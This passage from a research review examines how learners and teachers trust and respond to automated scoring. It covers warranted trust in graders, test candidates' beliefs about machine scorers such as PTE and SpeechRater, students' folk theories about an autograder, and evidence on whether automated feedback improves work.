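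Finally, small experiments can miss real effects. With groups the size of Orgill and colleagues', researchers would have a good chance of detecting an effect only if it were close to half a standard deviation or larger. A smaller effect could easily be statistically significant in one experiment and not in the next, even if explanations worked equally well in both.

### Trust and warranted trust

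Trust in an automated scorer is warranted when it depends on the quality of the scores, so that people accept accurate ones and question wrong ones. If a scorer gives a good essay a low mark, the learner should doubt and challenge it. More trust is therefore not always better, and an explanation can increase trust without making it more warranted.

Suppose a scorer is right 90 percent of the time. The table shows how learners might respond to two invented explanations. One only reassures them that the system is accurate and fair, while the other shows which features lowered the score, so they can check those features against their work.

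| Explanation | Correct scores accepted | Wrong scores accepted | All scores accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 50% | 77% |
| Reassuring | 90% | 80% | 89% |
| Informative | 90% | 20% | 83% |

The informative explanation is clearly better than the reassuring one, because learners who see it accept just as many correct scores and catch far more of the wrong ones. The reassuring explanation would probably still do better in a survey of general trust, because learners who see it accept more scores overall.

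These experiments don't show whether an explanation helped learners trust correct scores more than incorrect ones. In the Chinese scenarios, there was no work to grade, so a score could not be right or wrong. Kizilcec compared each grade with the learner's own estimate, not with an expert's judgment, so a learner who overrated a weak essay would count as disappointed even if the peers had graded it correctly. Orgill and colleagues used a real grader that sometimes made mistakes, but they surveyed students about the exercise as a whole, so the responses could not show whether students trusted the correct grades more.

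An honestly reported accuracy figure can also make students too confident in a grader. Orgill and colleagues aimed to test their grader on at least 20 student answers per question. If it graded 18 of 20 correctly, students would see an accuracy of 90 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 70 to 97 percent. The display included the number of answers tested, which was good practice, but students without statistical training may not have realised how uncertain the figure was.

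Learners are also likely to notice some errors more than others. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, studied how students reacted to mistakes by an AI grader that marked the same kind of code descriptions. According to Orgill and colleagues' summary, students were less likely to suspect an error when the grader accepted a wrong answer, and these errors harmed their learning. When it rejected a correct answer, only some students learned less, while others, probably those more engaged in the activity, were less affected.

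This finding exposes a gap in the explanation Orgill and colleagues gave their students. They warned students that an answer marked incorrect might be right, but not that an answer marked correct might be wrong. Students may need the second warning more, because they have much less reason to question a result when the grader accepts their answer.

People's stated trust is also a poor guide to whether they will correct a wrong score. In the experiment with teachers in Greece, the teachers were slower to correct harsh marks labelled as coming from AI. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, reports that they accepted such marks despite saying they distrusted AI. From a questionnaire alone, a researcher would have expected these teachers to catch the errors.

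## What do learners think of automated scores and feedback, and do they use them?

Learners who don't know how a scorer works still form theories about what earns a high score, and many change how they speak, write or study as a result. Their opinions of automated scoring also vary more than a single trust rating can capture. Many language test candidates prefer a machine to an examiner, while students on courses tend to welcome automated feedback more than automated grades.

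### What test candidates think the machine rewards

In late 2022, Zhang, Hoang and colleagues surveyed 99 people who had taken English tests, mostly for study or migration, and interviewed 16 (*Test-takers have a say*, 2023). They compared two machine-scored tests, Pearson's PTE and the Duolingo English Test, with IELTS and TOEFL, which were scored mainly by people. Richardson, Leaton Gray and colleagues surveyed more than 400 PTE candidates and interviewed 21 for *Computer-based tests and machine marking*, a University College London study in partnership with Pearson.

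The interviewees described a number of ways in which they had adapted their English to the program.

| What candidates believed | What they did |
|---|---|
| Continuous speech scores well | Kept talking and repeated their answers |
| Hesitations and corrections lose points | Dropped "umm" and left slips of the tongue uncorrected |
| The program looks for keywords | Said keywords fluently, without regard to grammar or logic |
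| It handles some voices better than others | Lowered their pitch or tried to sound British |
| It prefers plain writing | Wrote shorter phrases than for IELTS |

One candidate had heard that singing a song was better than staying silent. Another was advised to use her hands less and speak "more like a robot".

Many also memorised templates, which are ready-made sentences with gaps for the topic, but about as many of Zhang, Hoang and colleagues' interviewees had used templates for human-scored tests. The interviewees reported leaving mistakes uncorrected only for machine-scored tests. This is a bad habit to practise, because repairing misunderstandings is part of interactional competence, and a speaker who has learned never to go back and fix a sentence will be harder to talk to.

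In the survey, 55 percent of those who had taken a machine-scored test admitted using strategies to raise their scores, compared with 7 percent for human-scored tests. The exact figures are doubtful, because at most 37 respondents had taken a machine-scored test, and no whole number of people out of 37 or fewer gives the published 55.36 percent. The researchers may have averaged the results for the two tests without saying so.

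Neither study checked whether the tactics worked. One candidate scored 90 in speaking after several failures and credited coaching on pace and intonation. But people who keep retaking a test will sometimes do better by chance and credit whatever they tried last. One of Richardson and colleagues' interviewees had taken the PTE 14 times.

Most of the people Zhang, Hoang and colleagues interviewed had learned about the marking from language schools, websites or friends. The testing companies publish information about it, but some interviewees found this hard to understand. According to one PTE candidate, schools in China had collected thousands of score reports to work out how much each task counted. A company that says little about its scorer therefore leaves coaches to explain it, and they may be wrong and make money selling tricks.

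### Preparing for SpeechRater

Researchers call the effect of a test on learning and teaching "washback". *Challenges and opportunities for spoken English learning and instruction* (Gong, 2023) studied the washback of SpeechRater, the ETS program that has scored TOEFL speaking answers alongside human raters since 2019. Gong surveyed 153 students at a Chinese university who had taken the test in the previous six months. They rated their agreement with 30 statements about SpeechRater's effect on them, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

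| Reported effect or activity | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Looking for grammar mistakes in their own speech | 4.11 |
| Taking mock tests | 4.10 |
| Preparation helped them get a higher score from SpeechRater | 3.99 |
| Motivation to learn pronunciation | 3.83 |
| Use of phone apps for spoken English | 3.65 |
| Preparation improved their spoken English | 3.61 |
| Motivation to learn to speak appropriately | 3.52 |
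| Motivation to join in casual conversation | 2.88 |

The students evidently thought SpeechRater gave more weight to accuracy and delivery than to ideas. One interviewee, an English major, prepared templates because she found the program too strict about surface features and insensitive to content. She said this later hurt her improvised speeches in class. Another wrote out and memorised his answers, and became reluctant to practise with other people. He blamed coaching courses that spent most of their time on tricks such as using advanced expressions, and thought candidates and teachers should know that human raters' scores also count.

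The last suggestion seems sensible because the TOEFL rubric includes how well a speaker develops the topic, and a candidate who believes that no human is listening has less reason to develop it.

Gong's survey can't show how much of this is due to SpeechRater. Most of its statements named the program as the cause (for instance, that its use "has motivated me to learn English pronunciation"), and there was no comparison group preparing for a test scored only by people. Students would take mock tests for any important exam. TOEFL candidates also speak to a computer whether a person or a program scores the recording, and that alone might discourage them from practising conversation.

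Students who found reciting templates more helpful had slightly lower speaking scores (a correlation of −.19), and those whom SpeechRater had encouraged to use speaking apps had higher ones (.29). Both correlations control for students' own ratings of their proficiency. But students are not very good judges of their own English, so the first correlation may only reflect weaker speakers relying more on templates.

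Students who knew more about automated scoring reported more benefits for their learning, including more practice, greater interest and clearer goals. The relationships were weak, and students who like technology may just be more positive about automated scoring. There was no sign that knowing more led students to recite more templates. One computer science student avoided templates and practised speaking instead because he believed, perhaps wrongly, that the program would detect them and mark him down.

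### Why many candidates prefer a machine

Even so, most candidates in these surveys considered machine scoring fair. In Zhang, Hoang and colleagues' survey, 78 percent of those who had taken machine-scored tests called them unbiased, compared with 50 percent for TOEFL and 31 percent for IELTS. Interviewees worried that a human examiner might be in a bad mood or dislike an accent. In Richardson and colleagues' survey, 83 percent thought the PTE was fair, although nearly half had scored lower than they expected.

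Pearson's own survey had similar results. In *Test Taker Perspectives*, Barrow (2025) reports that 77 percent of 663 candidates agreed that tests marked by AI are "fair, reliable and trustworthy", and 81 percent agreed that AI scoring is more objective than human scoring. The first question combined three judgments, so a candidate who thought the scores fair but unreliable had no good way to answer. The respondents had also taken a trial version that universities did not accept, so less depended on the result.

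People who choose a machine-scored test are likely to think better of machine scoring than people who avoid such tests. In Zhang, Hoang and colleagues' survey, 17 of the 24 people who had taken more than one test had switched from IELTS to the PTE. The main reasons included faster results, availability and the belief that the PTE was easier, which have little to do with score quality.

In interviews, some learners raised doubts that the percentages don't show. Several of Barrow's interviewees wanted a person involved as a safety net, especially for speaking. Some of Zhang, Hoang and colleagues' interviewees suspected that the program misheard high-pitched voices or strong accents. Their only evidence was their own and their friends' scores, but a testing organisation could check the suspicion by comparing machine and human scores for such speakers.

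Few candidates would find out through an appeal. A re-mark cost at least $120 for the PTE, and Duolingo offered none. Interviewees who had considered appealing scores on various tests also thought the result was unlikely to change, and some feared losing points.

### False theories about an autograder

Students can form false theories about a grader even when they use it every week. *Attitudes Surrounding an Imperfect AI Autograder* (Hsu, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports on a survey and interviews of students in a university computing course, where a program graded short written answers for homework and exams. The program was right about 90 percent of the time.

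Some students believed that the program only looked for keywords, or that its developers had not used real students' answers. Hsu and colleagues call such beliefs folk theories and found that they could lead students to use poor strategies for writing answers. Suppose a question asks what a piece of code does, and the right answer is that it collects the numbers before the first positive one. A student who thinks the program only looks for keywords might write "loops through list, checks positive, returns list". These words are all relevant, but they don't explain the code's purpose.

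The students' keyword theory may have been partly right. Two of Hsu's co-authors, Fowler and Zilles, helped build a grader for this kind of question that Orgill and colleagues describe as a simple statistical model of the words in an answer. If the students were using a grader of that type, individual words did affect the result. Their mistake would have been to think that collecting the right words was the best way to write an answer, because the developers had fitted the model to ordinary sentences. In that case, just telling students that the keyword theory was wrong would have misled them. It would have been more helpful to explain that complete, natural descriptions scored best.

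Students also thought the program rejected more answers than a person would, which made them less satisfied with it. They wished they had received more instruction on how to use it.

### When the grader is wrong

Li and colleagues found that wrongly accepting an answer damaged learning more than wrongly rejecting one, so students who complain about strictness are complaining about the less harmful error. An accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between the two. Suppose two graders each mark 100 answers with 90 percent accuracy. If the first wrongly rejects ten correct answers, ten students may be annoyed and waste some time. If the second wrongly accepts ten incorrect answers, ten students are told that their mistakes are right. Students would probably still prefer the second grader.

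For practice exercises, developers could therefore set a grader to reject doubtful answers, provided that it prompts students to try again. The same setting would be unfair in an examination, even if the grader were equally accurate, because a wrong rejection loses the student marks and they can't resubmit.

Specific feedback might also help students notice when the program has wrongly accepted their answer. Unlike a tick, the reply "You explained that the code stops at the first positive number" would give a student who had written nothing of the kind a chance to spot the error.

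Students don't always judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) compared computing students' reactions to tutors presented as human or AI. Students reported five mistakes by each kind of tutor, with no consistent difference in how they reacted. One student excused the AI tutor because AI has a poor memory, and another excused the human tutor because people make mistakes. With only ten mistakes, the study could easily have missed a difference.

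Students may be readier to challenge a machine than a teacher, though. In EdSurge's *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, a teacher describes students who say that the AI graded their work wrong but would be much slower to say that the teacher had. The tool had occasionally missed faint writing or the edge of a cropped page, and the teacher restored the points. This is one teacher's impression, but the contrast with language tests makes sense, since these students could appeal for free to someone they knew.

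### Feedback is more welcome than a final grade

Surveys often ask whether students accept "AI marking" without saying what the mark is for. Dickinson writes in Wonkhe that British students tend to be "vehemently opposed" when asked if academics should be able to use AI in marking, though he gives no figures. He argues that such questions are too crude because they don't specify the kind of marking or whether a person takes part.

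More careful questionnaires have separate questions about feedback and grades. *Autograding Mathematical Induction Proofs with Natural Language Processing* (2024) asked students whether they were comfortable using an autograder for feedback while preparing for quizzes, and then whether they were comfortable with one grading the quizzes, "given that I can still regrade my work with human graders". Because the second question assumes that students can get a human regrade, agreement with it would not mean that they accept a machine's grade as final.

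In Orgill and colleagues' experiment, students were slightly keener on using the grader to prepare for exams than to grade them. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in schools, in a pilot study with 19 teachers. Students appreciated immediate feedback but were sceptical of grading by AI alone, and teachers valued the quick comments but distrusted the scores.

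This doesn't necessarily contradict the language-test surveys. A PTE candidate may reasonably prefer a machine to an examiner they don't know, but a student on a course is comparing the machine with a teacher who knows their work and can talk about it with them afterwards.

### Markly in Singapore

Singapore's education ministry has built Markly, a tool that comments on essays and other long answers. Teachers can edit or reject any comment before students see it. Tushara (2026) reports in *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* that geography teachers in secondary schools and junior colleges can already use Markly, and that some secondary schools are trying it for English, history and social studies.

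Ghazali Abdul Wahab, who leads English teaching at Canberra Secondary School, first marked three to five scripts in detail so that the program, Markly, could imitate his style. Markly then commented on content and language separately. It might suggest a more engaging introduction, or point out a grammatical mistake and explain what type it was.

When Tushara visited in August, the students were on the sixth draft of a social media post they had begun two weeks earlier. Ghazali estimated that marking six rounds by hand would have taken almost a whole term, compared with three weeks using Markly. He chose not to use the program's grades because he wanted students to concentrate on improving their work, and he graded the final version himself.

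One of his students, Chloe Loh, said the program sometimes used complicated terms, while her teacher knew her weak spots and explained them in a way she understood. Even specific comments can be useless to a learner who doesn't know the terms they use.

The value of the teacher's review depends on how carefully teachers do it. Keulemans, Meller and colleagues (2026), in *The X-AIssessment Assistant*, showed seven Belgian teaching assistants a prototype that scored essays and gave reasons for every criterion. Some said AI could save time on language and referencing, and one would accept those scores almost blindly. They kept this view after learning that the program's language scores agreed less well with people's scores than its content scores did. Four worried about the amount of text they would have to read, so adding explanations could make a rushed review more likely. Leaving out the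 grades, as Ghazali did, avoids anchoring teachers on a number, but a teacher with thirty scripts and six drafts might still let a wrong comment through.

### Do learners act on the feedback?

Ghazali's students wrote six drafts, and he could hardly have given feedback on that schedule by himself. This is evidence that they used the automated feedback, but not that their writing improved. Most of the studies that measured improvement come from programming and mathematics, where a program can often check whether a revision is correct. Revisions to essays are harder to judge, because a writer can follow a comment and make the text worse.

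*Auto-grader Feedback Utilization and Its Impacts* (2025) followed 199 students in a Python course at five American community colleges. Students who checked the auto-grader's feedback between two submissions were more likely to improve their score. Conscientious students may be more likely both to read feedback and to improve, so reading it may not have caused all of the difference.

*PyEvalAI* (2025) describes a system that graded computing exercises and gave students immediate comments. Most students' scores rose over repeated attempts. The pattern was very similar when the researchers used tutors' grades instead of the AI's, so students were not just learning to get higher scores from the AI without doing better work. Yet tutors had to correct the AI's comments on 93 of the 277 solutions, about a third, and its score on 95. Students apparently made progress with often imperfect feedback,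 although some would have improved just by trying again.

The best evidence for specific feedback comes from Zhao, Silva and Poulsen's (2025) study of mathematical proofs, which Orgill and colleagues summarise. A language model identified which part of the rubric a student's proof did not meet, and the program then showed a comment that people had written in advance for that problem. Students with access to this grader wrote proofs that scored 11 percent better than those of students without it, but only about half said they were satisfied with the grader and that it had helped them improve their proofs.

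Satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether feedback works. Students may resent being told repeatedly that a proof is incomplete, even if this gets them to complete it. But the comparison group had no autograder, so the study doesn't show whether the specific comments helped more than a bare score and another attempt would have.

Some learners want more detail. Several people interviewed by Zhang, Hoang and colleagues dismissed as useless their test reports, which gave general descriptions of broad score ranges. One person interviewed by Richardson and colleagues thought that separate results for vocabulary and grammar would help in preparing for a better score. Neither study tracked what candidates did with their reports.

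None of these studies randomly assigned learners to receive a bare score, general comments or feedback on named features, and then compared their revisions. Such an experiment would also need a new task without feedback, because a better second draft may show only that the student can follow instructions. In Orgill and colleagues' experiment, students received written feedback on their code descriptions and then answered new versions of the initial questions. Their scores did not improve significantly, though the exercise was short and each test had only five questions.

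Schools piloting Markly could give it to some classes before others and compare the first drafts that students in each group write for their next assignment. This would apply Beigman Klebanov and Madnani's standard for teaching software.
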